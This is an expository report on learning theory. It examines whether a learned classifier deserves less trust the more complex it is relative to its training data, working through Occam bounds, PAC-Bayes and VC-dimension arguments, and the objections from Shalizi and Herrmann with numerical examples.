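# Trusting learned classifiers less the more complex they are relative to their data: arguments and limits

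## What the heuristic says

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to every possible input. A spam filter, for example, labels each message "spam" or "not spam". Learning programs build classifiers from examples that people have already labelled, and the classifiers then label inputs that nobody has checked. One rule of thumb is that a complicated classifier learned from few examples deserves less trust on new cases than a simple one learned from the same examples.

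*Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* (Yudkowsky, 2008), an essay on how minds form categories, gives a small example. The numbers 2, 14 and 8 are marked plus, and 3, 23 and 9 are marked minus. Most people guess that plus means "even". Other rules fit the six numbers just as well. The table lists four of them as conditions in the programming language Python, where % gives the remainder after division.

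| Rule for a plus | In Python | Characters | Label for 10 | Label for 26 | Label for 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | `x%2==0` | 6 | + | + | − |
| Remainder 2 after division by 6 | `x%6==2` | 6 | − | + | − |
| On the list 2, 8, 14 | `x in(2,8,14)` | 12 | − | − | − |
| Even, with exceptions at 26 and 31 | `(x%2==0)!=(x in(26,31))` | 23 | + | − | + |

All four rules label the six examples correctly. On 26, "even" gives a plus and the rule with exceptions gives a minus, and the examples don't show which label is correct. If the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 100, 2⁹⁴ classifiers (about 2 × 10²⁸) label the six examples correctly. For each of the other 94 numbers, exactly half of those classifiers give a plus.

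So a learner needs some preference among rules that does not come from the examples. Yudkowsky makes the same point with a learner that must pick good days for tennis from four weather attributes. There are 24 kinds of day, so there are 16,777,216 possible rules. A compact format that gives each attribute either one required value or "anything" can express 109 of them. With forty yes-or-no attributes there are over a trillion possible inputs, and a learner open to every rule would have to see every input before it could label them all.

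The heuristic is to trust a learned classifier less on new inputs the more complex it is relative to its examples and to the other classifiers available. It favours "even" over the rule with exceptions, and so it favours labelling 26 a plus. It has no standard wording or recognised author, but there are similar ideas. On the forum LessWrong, for instance, michael h describes a "complexity penalty", which means giving an explanation less credence because it is complicated.

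### The terms

The learner builds a classifier from the training set, D, which has n labelled examples; here n is 6. The target is the labelling the learner is meant to recover. Suppose for now that the target is evenness.

Under the usual assumption, which Sterkenburg (2024) sets out in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, a fixed but unknown distribution produces each example independently of the rest, and the classifier then faces further inputs from the same distribution, called same-source inputs. In the example, these could be numbers picked at random from 1 to 100. Having to label numbers between 1,000 and 2,000 instead would be a distribution shift.

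The generalisation gap is a classifier's error rate on same-source inputs minus its error rate on the training set. All four rules have a training error of zero, so the gap is the share of new numbers that each gets wrong. If the target is evenness, "even" has no gap. The list misses 47 of the 50 even numbers up to 100, a gap of 47 percentage points. "Remainder 2 after division by 6" misses 33, although it is exactly as short as "even". The rule with exceptions is the longest of the four, but its gap is only 2 points because it gets two numbers in a hundred wrong. Even in a toy case, then, a more complex rule can make fewer errors than a simpler one, but the heuristic is meant for someone who does not yet know the target.

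Description length is the number of bits needed to write a classifier down in a code fixed in advance. At eight bits a character, the Python conditions take 48, 48, 96 and 184 bits. The code must be fixed in advance because anyone who could choose the language afterwards could give the rule with exceptions a one-character name. More generally, Sterkenburg points out that for any classifier that is simple in one language, someone can design another language in which it is complex.

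Kolmogorov complexity, written K(c), depends less on how a person happened to phrase a rule. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the classifier c on a chosen universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program. LessWrong's *Kolmogorov Complexity* gives the same definition for data: the size of the shortest program, in a fixed language, that prints the data and nothing else. No general procedure computes K exactly. The length of any working program is an upper bound, and there may be a shorter program that lowers it. The Python expression `~x%2` picks out the even numbers in four characters, while the table takes six. Changing the machine shifts K by at most a constant that does not depend on c, but for very short rules the constant can be larger than K itself, so this report uses Python lengths in place of K from here on.

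Conditional complexity, K(c | D), is the length of the shortest program that produces c when given D as input. If P is the list of numbers marked plus in D, the third rule in the table can be written as `x in P`, which shortens it from twelve characters to six. The rule with exceptions can't be shortened this way because neither 26 nor 31 occurs in D.

Complexity need not be measured in bits. *The Relationship Between Occam's Razor and Convergent Guessing* (Wolpert, 1990) lists other measures then in use, including the number of axioms in a theory, the number of hidden neurons or weights in a neural network, and the number of states in a Turing machine (a simple abstract computer).

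### Relative to the data

The phrase "relative to the data" has at least three readings. The ratio reading divides K(c) by n, giving the classifier's complexity in bits per example. The conditional reading uses K(c | D), which counts only the information in the classifier that is not already in its data. The excess reading subtracts the complexity of the simplest classifier that fits D from K(c), leaving the complexity that the examples did not require. The figures for the four rules are as follows.

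| Rule | Ratio (bits per example) | Length given D (bits) | Excess (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 8 | 48 | 0 |
| Remainder 2 after division by 6 | 8 | 48 | 0 |
| On the list | 16 | 48 | 48 |
| Even, with exceptions | 30.7 | 184 | 136 |

The readings first give different results for the list. It is worse than "even" by the ratio and the excess, but the two classifiers tie by conditional complexity, because a classifier that only repeats its training set adds almost nothing to it. More data would widen this difference, because the full description of the list grows with every new positive example, while its description given D stays at six characters.

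The three measures differ even more when the labels are random. Suppose someone labels 1,000 numbers, drawn from a very wide range, by tossing a coin. Almost certainly no rule that fits them is much shorter than 1,000 bits. The simplest rule that fits has an excess of zero by definition. Its conditional complexity is also low, because anyone who has D can nearly identify the rule from the description "the first rule in a fixed list that fits D". Yet it will be right about half the time on new numbers. Only the ratio, at about one bit per example, indicates the problem. The ratio is also the quantity used in the Occam bound, a theorem that limits a classifier's error on inputs from the same source as its training data.

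The ratio can also be low when there is little reason to trust a classifier on a particular input. Suppose the numbers run up to a million and the training set holds 6,000 of them, all labelled by evenness, but not 26 or 31. The rule with exceptions still fits, and its ratio has dropped to 0.03 bits per example. That low figure fairly reflects the rule's overall error, which is two numbers in a million. But the excess is still 136 bits, and a person who wants to know about 26 has no better reason than before to accept the rule's answer of minus.

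### Relative to other classifiers

A classifier's description can refer to other classifiers. If a program for "even" is already in the library under the name E, the rule with exceptions becomes `E(x)!=(x in(26,31))`, which is 19 characters instead of 23. The description shrinks much more when a new classifier is a small edit of a large old one, because only the edit has to be written down. But once the rule with exceptions is itself in the library, a second copy adds almost no length, even though it gives 26 the same doubtful minus as the original.

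Alternatively, the other classifiers can be treated as rivals, by asking which of them fit the examples equally well and what labels they give to a new input. "Even" and "remainder 2 after division by 6" have identical figures in every column of the second table, but they disagree on 33 of the numbers from 1 to 100, including 10. This situation, in which several classifiers fit about equally well but differ on new inputs, is called predictive multiplicity. The disagreement is a reason to doubt the label of 10, and the complexity of "even" alone could not reveal it. The two rules agree on 26, so comparing rivals can justify different degrees of trust for different inputs, whereas a classifier's K(c)/n is the same for every input.

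### Ancestry

The heuristic's oldest ancestor is Ockham's razor. Sober (2026), in *Ockham's Razor*, quotes the fourteenth-century philosopher William of Ockham as writing that "plurality should not be posited without necessity", and adds that he was not the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* calls the link between Ockham and the modern principle very tenuous, and Shalizi (2016), in *Occam's Razor*, denies that Ockham stated the principle in any of its common modern senses. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, put numbers on the preference for simplicity by assigning prior probabilities to sequences of symbols according to the lengths of the inputs that make a universal machine print them. Andrei Kolmogorov reached similar conclusions independently in 1963–64, and the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* raises the question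 whether "Solomonoff complexity" would be a fairer name than "Kolmogorov complexity". Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, brought the idea into statistics as the principle of minimum description length, which is to pick the model that allows the observed data to be written in the fewest digits. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth (1987), in *Occam's razor*, applied the idea to learned classifiers. They showed that a fast method for finding a nearly minimal hypothesis consistent with any set of examples is also a learning algorithm in the sense of the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, which means roughly that it will probably end with a small error on inputs from the same source. They coined the term "Occam algorithm" for such methods, as *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* notes. Keinath-Esmail (2023), in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms*,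 strengthens a 1990 result in the reverse direction, which says that whatever is learnable in Valiant's sense is learnable by an Occam algorithm, provided that adding a list of exceptions to a rule in the family always gives another rule in the family.

### Convenience, truth and error

People who praise simple rules may mean that they are convenient, that they are more likely to be true, or that they make fewer mistakes on new cases. Writers often conflate these claims, but evidence for one is rarely evidence for another.

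The preference for simple rules is easiest to defend on grounds of convenience, because a short rule is quicker to state, check and use. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos, whom Sterkenburg quotes, calls preferring simplicity for its own sake the "first razor". Sober grants that people find simple theories beautiful and easy to understand, but points out that this does not make simplicity relevant to truth.

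The philosopher Richard Swinburne defends the strongest form of the claim about truth. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that the simplest available hypothesis is, other things being equal, the most likely to be true, and that this is an ultimate principle knowable without observation. Shalizi doubts that the shared preference for simple theories is any guide to truth. Karl Popper had earlier objected to a 1921 proposal by Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys to give simpler equations higher prior probabilities. As Sober recounts, Popper replied that simpler theories are often less probable. For example, a straight line is a special case of a quadratic curve, so any data that lie on a straight line also lie on a curve in the quadratic family.

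Domingos's "second razor" is the principle that, of two classifiers with the same training error, the simpler should be preferred because it is likely to err less on new cases. Wolpert defines Occam's razor in much the same way, as a claim about better guesses, on average, for inputs outside the examples. In statistics, Hirotugu Akaike's 1973 formula estimates a model's predictive accuracy from its fit and its number of adjustable parameters. Sober says the formula appeals to working scientists because they are familiar with making a theory fit perfectly by adding complexity and then seeing it fail on new data.

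The heuristic needs only this claim about error, which can hold when the claim about truth fails. If the target is the rule with exceptions at 26 and 31, "even" is false but still labels 98 of the first 100 numbers correctly. In *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, Shalizi (2010) uses this distinction to argue against treating theorems about classification error as proofs of Occam's razor, which he takes to be about truth.

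Even the claim about error does not follow from the definitions. Wolpert objects that code length and parameter count describe how a classifier is built, whereas accuracy depends only on the labels it gives. The rule "even" gives 26 the same label whether its program is four characters long or six, so shortening the program cannot make that label more reliable.

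## How a short description limits error on similar cases

If the correct label is whether a number is even, the rule "remainder 2 after division by 6" mislabels 33 of the numbers from 1 to 100, yet it fits all six training examples. If six numbers are drawn at random from that range, the rule has about a 9% chance (0.67⁶) of labeling them all correctly. For sixty numbers, the chance is about four in a hundred billion. A rule with a high error rate therefore has little chance of fitting many examples. The Occam bound combines this with the fact that few classifiers have short descriptions.

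### From one classifier to many

Suppose a single classifier is chosen before anyone looks at the examples, and let e be its error rate on inputs from the same source. Because the n examples are independent, the classifier labels all of them correctly with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−en). Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, sets exp(−en) equal to a small probability δ and solves for e, which gives ln(1/δ)/n. A classifier with a higher error rate than this has at most a δ chance of labeling every example correctly. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the threshold is 0.3%.

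But a learner sees the examples before it chooses a classifier. It searches through many classifiers for one that fits, and a large enough search will find a bad one that fits by luck. Suppose it searches 2²⁰ classifiers, about a million, which is the most that 20 bits can distinguish. If each has an error rate of 1%, each has about 1 chance in 23,000 of fitting all 1,000 examples, so on average about 45 of them will fit. If each has an error rate of 2%, the chance that any of them fits is below 0.2%.

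The last figure relies on the union bound, which states that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. In a class of M classifiers, the chance that some classifier with an error rate above e fits all n examples is therefore at most M(1 − e)ⁿ. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives this derivation and connects it to description length. Specifying one of M classifiers takes log₂ M bits, rounded up, so every classifier in a small class has a short description.

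The error bound depends on the size of the class, M, through the term ln M. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) attributes this term to having to learn which of M predictors is best. The term does not apply when a finished classifier is tested on fresh examples. If the classifier labels 1,000 fresh examples correctly, the 0.3% threshold applies however long its description is. Complexity matters here only because the learner uses the same examples to choose a classifier and to judge it.

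### The Occam bound

A bound based on counting classifiers gives each one an equal share of the failure probability δ, so it fails when there are infinitely many classifiers. The Occam bound instead gives each classifier c a share of 2^(−K(c)) × δ, so classifiers with shorter descriptions get larger shares.

The shares must not add up to more than δ. They never do if the code is prefix-free, meaning that no description is the beginning of another. For example, the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 are prefix-free, and their weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 add up to 1. Python conditions are also prefix-free if each one ends with a line break, which adds eight bits. Kolmogorov complexity has a prefix version, in which every program marks its own end, and *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) uses it to define weights proportional to 2^(−K(c)). *A PAC-Bayesian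 Tutorial with A Dropout Bound* (2013) allows the weights to be any probabilities P(c) that do not depend on the examples.

The remaining step is to find the error rate at which a classifier's chance of fitting by luck equals its share:

exp(−en) = 2^(−K(c)) × δ

Solving for e gives a ceiling for each classifier. One whose error rate is above its own ceiling has a smaller chance than its share of fitting all the examples, and all the shares together come to at most δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that makes no training error satisfies

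error ≤ (K(c) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

This holds for all classifiers at once, so the learner may use any method to pick any classifier that fits. No one needs to know K(c) exactly, because any description of c in the code gives a valid ceiling, though a longer description gives a higher one.

With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the ln(1/δ) term is 3.0 and each bit of description adds 0.69 to it. The error ceiling is then 1.7% for a 20-bit classifier, 35% for a 500-bit classifier and an uninformative 139% for a 2,000-bit classifier. The formula can exceed 100% because exp(−en) only approximates (1 − e)ⁿ. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) avoids the approximation and gets 1 − exp(−(K(c) ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n), which stays below 100%. This lowers the three ceilings to 1.7%, 30% and 75%. A 75% ceiling is still useless for a problem with two labels, because random guessing is wrong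 only half the time.

This more exact version gives an upper bound of 50.1% on the error of the 1,000-bit rule that fits the previous section's coin-toss labels. The rule's true error is about 50%, so the bound is almost perfectly tight. Langford proves that nobody can improve the Occam bound in general without extra information.

The six numbers from the first example are far too few for the bound to be useful. With its line break, "even" takes 56 bits, which puts the ceiling on its error at almost 700%. Lowering that ceiling to 10% would take 419 examples, or 1,361 for the rule with exceptions at 26 and 31. A shorter code would not solve this, because the simple formula gives a ceiling of 50% after six examples even for a classifier that someone chose in advance. People who feel sure of "even" after six numbers must be relying on something else, such as experience with number puzzles.

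The 95% in these examples is a probability over possible training sets. It depends on the assumption that the data are drawn independently from one distribution, which Langford calls the only unverifiable assumption in the theory. His own example, predicting rain from daily observations, satisfies it only roughly, since the weather on neighbouring days is related. Sterkenburg adds that this probability, which applies before the training set is drawn, is not the probability that the chosen classifier is good. Drawing a conclusion about that classifier takes a further step, such as the statistician Ronald Fisher's argument that either the error is below the ceiling or something rare has happened.

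### When no classifier fits perfectly

Sakakibara points out in *Occam Algorithms for Learning from Noisy Examples* that the theorem in Blumer and colleagues' *Occam's razor* assumed noise-free examples. Real labels contain mistakes, so even a good classifier will usually make some training errors.

The derivation then needs a replacement for (1 − e)ⁿ. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, supplies one. For a classifier that someone chose in advance, the chance that its training error is more than s below its true error is at most exp(−2ns²). Setting this equal to the classifier's share of δ gives the noisy version of the bound:

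generalisation gap ≤ √((K(c) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

*Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* states the theorem in this form, with ln(1/P(c)) in place of K(c) ln 2. According to *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021), the method converts any bound for a fresh test set into a bound for the training set.

Under this formula, the gap for a 20-bit classifier with 1,000 examples could be as large as 9.2 percentage points, whereas the ceiling without training errors was 1.7%. Langford attributes the difference to how much error counts vary. A classifier that is wrong half the time makes about 500 errors in 1,000 examples, give or take 16, while one that is wrong 1% of the time makes about 10, give or take 3. A nearly perfect training record therefore gives a closer estimate of the true error. The square-root formula leaves this out,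 but a finer formula in Langford's tutorial takes the number of errors into account. For a 20-bit classifier with 10 errors in 1,000 examples, it gives a ceiling of 6.2% on the true error, compared with 10.2% from the square-root formula.

When training errors are allowed, a simpler classifier can have a lower error ceiling than one that fits better. Suppose a 20-bit classifier gets 50 of the 1,000 examples wrong and a 500-bit classifier gets none wrong. The short one has a ceiling of 14.2%, the sum of its 5% training error and a 9.2-point complexity term. The long one has a ceiling of 35% by the noise-free formula and 42% by the noisy one. *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL* describes a learning algorithm that picks the classifier with the smallest sum of training error and complexity term.

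### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") extend the argument to learners that spread weight over many classifiers. The learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over classifiers that does not depend on the examples. It ends with a posterior, a distribution that does depend on them, as defined in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification* (2026). It can then label a new input with a classifier drawn at random from the posterior. Alquier describes the result as a generalised union bound, in which the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior to the posterior replaces ln M. For a posterior Q and a prior P, this divergence is the sum over all classifiers of Q(c) ln(Q(c)/P(c)). If Q puts all its weight on one classifier, the sum is ln(1/P(c)), the same term as in the Occam bound.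 *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* shows that a standard PAC-Bayes bound is then slightly looser, because it has an extra term of ln(2√n)/n. If the prior covers 2²⁰ classifiers equally and the posterior covers 2¹⁵ of them equally, the divergence is 5 ln 2, compared with 20 ln 2 for a posterior on a single classifier. However, the bound then limits only the average error of those 32,768 classifiers, and a particular one may be much worse. The method also works for continuous families, and researchers have used it to compute bounds for real neural networks.

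### Ceilings and inverse proportion

The bound might seem to justify making the heuristic more precise by trusting a classifier in inverse proportion to its complexity per example. The table shows how the ceilings on error change with description length and the number of examples, at δ = 0.05.

| Description length | Error ceiling, no training errors, n = 1,000 | Same, n = 4,000 | Gap ceiling, noisy version, n = 1,000 | Same, n = 4,000 |
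|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1.7% | 0.4% | 9.2 points | 4.6 points |
| 500 bits | 35% | 8.7% | 42 points | 21 points |
| 2,000 bits | 139% | 35% | 83 points | 42 points |

Without training errors, the error ceiling is close to proportional to K(c)/n once the description is long enough to outweigh the ln(1/δ) term. Four times as many examples cut the ceiling to a quarter. In the noisy version they only halve it, because the ceiling depends on the square root of K(c)/n. "Inverse proportion" therefore describes the first case fairly well if trust means the reciprocal of the error ceiling, but poorly if it means guaranteed accuracy. With 1,000 examples and no training errors, doubling a description from 20 to 40 bits lowers the guaranteed accuracy only from 98.3% to 96.9%.

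A ceiling can also be far above the true error, so it is not an estimate of that error. In the earlier example with numbers up to a million and 6,000 examples, the rule with exceptions at 26 and 31 has a ceiling of 2.3%, more than 10,000 times its true error. A ceiling above 100% is not evidence that a classifier is bad, only that this code and this many examples give no guarantee about its error. A test on fresh examples might still provide one.

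The ceilings are high partly because they must hold for every distribution. Sterkenburg notes that these worst-case guarantees can be too pessimistic for many real problems, and cites 1992 experiments by David Cohn and Gerald Tesauro in which much smaller samples were enough. So although a low ceiling is good evidence for a classifier, a high one isn't evidence against it. Someone choosing between two untested classifiers can still reasonably prefer the one with the lower ceiling, though it may not always have the lower error.

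### Simple classes

Sterkenburg doubts that the complexity of an individual classifier is the right thing to measure, since that complexity depends on the language used to describe it. In his *Minds and Machines* paper, he instead defends a preference for simplicity with what he calls the "core argument", which concerns the class of classifiers from which the learner chooses.

His measure of a class is its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every possible way of labelling them, some classifier in the class gives exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, the rules that give a plus to every number above some threshold can give any single number either label. But no threshold gives the smaller of two numbers a plus and the larger a minus, so the VC dimension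 is 1, although there are infinitely many thresholds. A class's VC dimension can be very different from its number of adjustable parameters. The sine curves sin(αx) have only one parameter, α, but their VC dimension is infinite.

According to the central theorem of statistical learning theory, if a class has a finite VC dimension, then with enough examples the training errors of all its classifiers are probably close to their true errors, whatever the distribution. There is no such guarantee if the VC dimension is infinite. When it is finite, the gap between training error and true error is at most a constant times √((VC dimension + ln(1/δ))/n). This bound has the same form as the noisy Occam bound, with the VC dimension in place of K(c) ln 2.

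Sterkenburg makes a means-ends argument, reasoning from a goal to what is needed to reach it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) illustrates this reasoning with an ornithologist who wants to know whether all ravens are black. If they are, a method that never goes beyond the observed ravens will never give the right answer. The ornithologist therefore has a reason to generalise, even though the next raven could be white.

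The goal in the core argument is a learner that will probably find a classifier nearly as good as the best one in its class, whatever the distribution. This guarantee is possible only if the class has a finite VC dimension, and it is stronger when the dimension is lower. So a person who wants the guarantee should express what they already know about the problem in as simple a class as that knowledge permits, whether or not the target is simple.

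However, the guarantee is relative to the class, and even the best classifier in a class may be terrible. A class that contains only the classifier "even" has a VC dimension of 0, and a learner is certain to find its best member, but this doesn't help if the target is primality. Sterkenburg divides a learned classifier's error into two parts: the error of the best classifier in the class, and the extra error from failing to find it. A simple class keeps the second part small but often makes the first part larger. The theory limits only the second part, so any reason to think the class contains a good classifier has to come from background knowledge.

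This argument gives less support to the heuristic than it first seems to. A class with two members, "even" and the rule with exceptions, is very simple by Sterkenburg's measure, and both members get the same guarantee despite their different lengths. He quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who remarked in 1978 that the simplicity of the individual rules was "only incidental to the analysis", because any other set of the same size would have done as well. In practice, simple classes often contain simple rules. Straight lines, for example, form a smaller class than quadratic curves in the relevant sense, and they are also easier to describe. Sterkenburg accepts that this may explain why preferring simple classifiers often works, but not that it justifies the preference.

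### Trading fit for simplicity

The core argument requires committing to one small class, and in many problems nobody knows enough to choose one. Sterkenburg addresses this difficulty in an October 2025 preprint on regularization, the practice of adding a penalty for complexity to the training error. He defends a form called structural risk minimization. Before seeing the data, someone arranges a series of classes, such as polynomial curves of degree 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives each a weight. The weights divide δ among the classes, much as the Occam bound divides it among classifiers. The learner then picks the classifier with the smallest sum of training error and penalty, where the penalty grows with the VC dimension of the class and shrinks as the class's weight increases. If each class contains a single classifier with weight 2^(−K(c)), the penalties differ only because the weights do,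 and the method becomes the comparison of noisy Occam ceilings described above.

One objection is that this reasoning is circular. The philosopher John Norton argues that appeals to simplicity stand in for specific facts about a domain, so a preference for simple curves works only where those facts favour them. Similarly, Falco Bargagli Stoffi and two colleagues found in 2022 that learners with a complexity penalty had better bounds than learners without one when the data came from the simple class, but worse bounds when the data came from the complex class.

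Structural risk minimization can approach the lowest achievable error as the data grow without limit, whether or not the domain is simple. Sterkenburg finds this too weak as a reply, because getting close to that error may take an enormous amount of data. When there are only countably many possible inputs, even a learner that memorises its examples and answers "minus" to everything else has the same property. That learner produces the "on the list" rule from the first table.

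His main reply is that a learner who does not know where the best classifier lies can gain a lot from the penalty and lose only a little. Suppose there are 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100 and equal weights, and δ is 0.05. Without the penalty, the learner gets the same bound wherever the best classifier lies. With the penalty, the bound is 44% lower if the best classifier first appears in class 25, and only about 2% higher if it first appears in class 100. The bound improves for 95 of the 100 classes.

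That comparison helps little if the best classifier is in class 100 and the bound was too weak to use even without the penalty. Sterkenburg's response is that the user can still learn something from the classifier the learner picks. If it comes from an early class, the training error is a good guide to the true error, so a high training error is a sign that the class is unsuitable. If it comes from a late class despite the penalty, this suggests that the series was badly chosen. In both cases the user has a reason to design a new series.

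Regularization is therefore a sensible policy even for someone who doubts that the target is simple, though part of its value is in warning the user about failure rather than preventing it. As with a code for descriptions, the user must choose the classes and weights before seeing the examples. Otherwise, anyone could take a complicated classifier that fits the examples perfectly and put it in its own class at the head of the series. Its penalty would be small, but the guarantee would not apply. A user who redesigns the series after a warning therefore needs fresh examples to get a new guarantee.

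## Whether simplicity or advance commitment does the work

The proof of the Occam bound works for any shares of the failure probability δ that add up to at most δ, provided they are fixed before anyone sees the examples. Suppose someone swaps two shares in advance, giving the rule with exceptions at 26 and 31 the larger share that "even" had. A guarantee of at most 10% error then takes 419 examples for the rule with exceptions and 1,361 for "even", the reverse of the earlier figures. This suggests that the bound's advantage comes from committing to the shares before the data arrive, and that giving simpler rules larger shares is only one possible commitment.

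### A short list of long programs

Shalizi makes this objection in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*. He imagines a numbered list of all classification rules and keeps only those whose serial numbers have the form m^(m^m), where m is a prime number no larger than the number of examples. With 1,000 examples, the learner has 168 rules to choose from, one for each prime up to 1,000. The serial number is about 7.6 trillion for m = 3 and has nearly 700,000 digits for m = 7. If the list orders programs by length, the rule for m = 7 is about 2.3 million bits long, and the rule for m = 11 is almost a trillion bits long.

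The union bound depends only on the number of rules. If one of the 168 rules labels all 1,000 examples correctly, its error rate is below 0.8% with 95% confidence. The ordinary Occam bound gave a limit of 1.7% for a 20-bit classifier, so these very long programs get a better guarantee than a very short one. Shalizi concludes that simple rules have their guarantee because there are few of them. A learner restricted to one particular style of elaborate rule would do as well.

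His example has a weakness, because the rules are simple by at least one measure, Kolmogorov complexity. The Python expression `7**7**7` gives the serial number for m = 7 in seven characters. A short program can calculate that number, find the corresponding program on the list and run it. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't count running time, so K(c) is small for all 168 rules.

A list of random tables avoids the problem. Suppose someone makes 168 tables, each labeling every number from 1 to 10,000 by coin toss. Almost certainly, no program much shorter than 10,000 bits can produce any one of them from scratch. Yet if one of the tables matches 1,000 examples drawn at random from that range, its error is probably below 0.8%, the same guarantee as before.

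A defender of description length could answer that eight bits are enough to pick out one of 168 tables, so each table has a short description in a code built around the list. That is correct, but a classifier then counts as simple because it was on a short list, however long its description would be in any ordinary language.

In practice, the learner will almost certainly find no match in the list of coin-toss tables unless the target happens to resemble one of them, because each table otherwise has about one chance in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of matching all the examples. Committing to a list in advance makes a good fit trustworthy, but a good fit is likely only if the list contains something close to the target.

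### One classifier and a fresh test

The shortest useful list contains one classifier, finished before it is tested on, say, 1,000 fresh examples. If it labels them all correctly, its error rate is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence, however long its description is.

Anyone with enough labelled data can create this situation by setting some examples aside, training on the rest, and using the held-out examples only when the classifier is finished. The learner may have searched through any number of candidates during training, but the held-out examples played no part in that search. Errors on the test raise the upper bound on the true error rate, to about 1.7% for 10 errors in 1,000, but the bound still doesn't depend on the classifier's complexity. Langford argues that researchers should report classification results with this test set bound instead of their usual method.

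For inputs from the same source, a held-out test can therefore replace the heuristic. Someone who knows that a 2,000-bit classifier made no errors on 1,000 fresh examples has little reason to trust it less because of its length. The heuristic is still useful when data are scarce. Thirty fresh examples without an error lower the ceiling on the error rate only to about 10%, and someone with only thirty labelled examples may need all of them for training.

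People often use one test set to compare many classifiers. The bound then depends again on the number of classifiers, but this loosens it only modestly. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, consider someone who picks the best of 100 million models on 20,000 held-out examples. They put the gap between the chosen model's error on those examples and its true error below 3.4 percentage points, with more than 99% confidence. The formula they quote gives 2.4 points, so their figure is conservative. They use the calculation to explain a 2019 finding by Recht and colleagues that the best image classifiers kept almost the same ranking on newly collected test data.

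The calculation assumes that all 100 million models were chosen before anyone saw the test results. If researchers use those results to design their next model, simply counting the models no longer supports the guarantee, though fresh test data would restore it.

A test also measures only average error. In the earlier example with numbers up to a million, a test of 1,000 random numbers has about a 0.2% chance of including 26 or 31, so the rule with exceptions would almost certainly pass. That result would not be evidence about the correct label for 26.

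### Herrmann's "Anti-Occam" theorem

The philosopher Daniel Herrmann proved a theorem that applies the objection to the 1987 result of Blumer and colleagues on Occam algorithms. An Occam algorithm receives n examples of a target that can be described in ℓ bits. It must quickly find a classifier that fits all the examples and can be described in at most ℓᵃ × nᵇ bits, where a is at least 1 and b is at least 0 but less than 1.

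The limit on b keeps the output short relative to the data. For a 20-bit target with a = 1 and b = 1/2, the output may have 2,000 bits when there are 10,000 examples. That is 0.2 bits per example, and the Occam bound gives a ceiling of 14% on the error rate. With a million examples, the output may have 20,000 bits, or 0.02 bits per example, and the ceiling falls to 1.4%. The algorithm doesn't need to find the shortest classifier that fits the data, a problem that is computationally intractable for some kinds of rule.

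Herrmann (2020), in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, proves a very similar theorem for an algorithm that favours complex classifiers. If inputs are 10 bits long, there are 1,024 possible inputs and 2¹⁰²⁴ possible classifiers. An Occam algorithm might choose only from the million classifiers with the shortest descriptions, and the "Anti-Occam" algorithm only from the million with the longest. Both need the same number of examples because the two lists are the same size. So if the first theorem were a reason to prefer simple hypotheses, the second would be a reason to prefer complex ones.

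Herrmann himself thinks neither theorem supports either preference. In a longer conference abstract, he argues that learning succeeds when the learner can limit how fast its list of hypotheses grows and is sure to find an approximately correct one on it. The second condition requires the hypotheses to resemble one another enough that even a restricted list will contain a good substitute for the target. He says that success depends mostly on this unstated assumption.

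In a 2025 preprint, *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, Keinath-Esmail and Ard Louis point out in reply that Herrmann's version of the length limit leaves out ℓ, the length of the target. With ℓ included, an Occam algorithm is always allowed to return classifiers of the target's length, so the target itself is on the list of classifiers it can return and no similarity assumption is needed. The Anti-Occam algorithm has no such guarantee, because its list of the million longest classifiers will miss almost every target.

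They also doubt that "the most complex classifiers" is a well-defined group. Anyone can lengthen a program by adding instructions that do nothing, so each classifier has infinitely many descriptions and no longest one. Counting only the shortest description of each classifier would solve this, but finding that description can be intractable.

The last repair is to suppose that the learner knows the target is longer than some limit and admits every classifier beyond it. This makes the list far too big. With a limit of 20 bits, it includes all but a tiny fraction of the 2¹⁰²⁴ classifiers of 10-bit inputs. A guarantee of 10% error for that list takes about 7,100 examples, seven times the number of possible inputs, while the list of all classifiers with descriptions of up to 20 bits needs 176.

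In comments added to his note, Shalizi sympathises with much of the reply but thinks it unfair to call the Anti-Occam algorithms ill-defined. He considers them well-defined and dependent on the choice of representation, just as the original Occam algorithms are.

The reply refutes the claim that the two algorithms are equally good. A learner that sorts classifiers by length can begin with the shortest and raise the limit until something fits, without knowing anything about the target beforehand. It cannot work in the opposite direction, because there is no longest classifier to start from. The same point applies to the weights in the Occam bound, which must total at most 1 for the proof to work. If every classifier on an infinite list had at least as much weight as the simpler ones before it, the total would be infinite.

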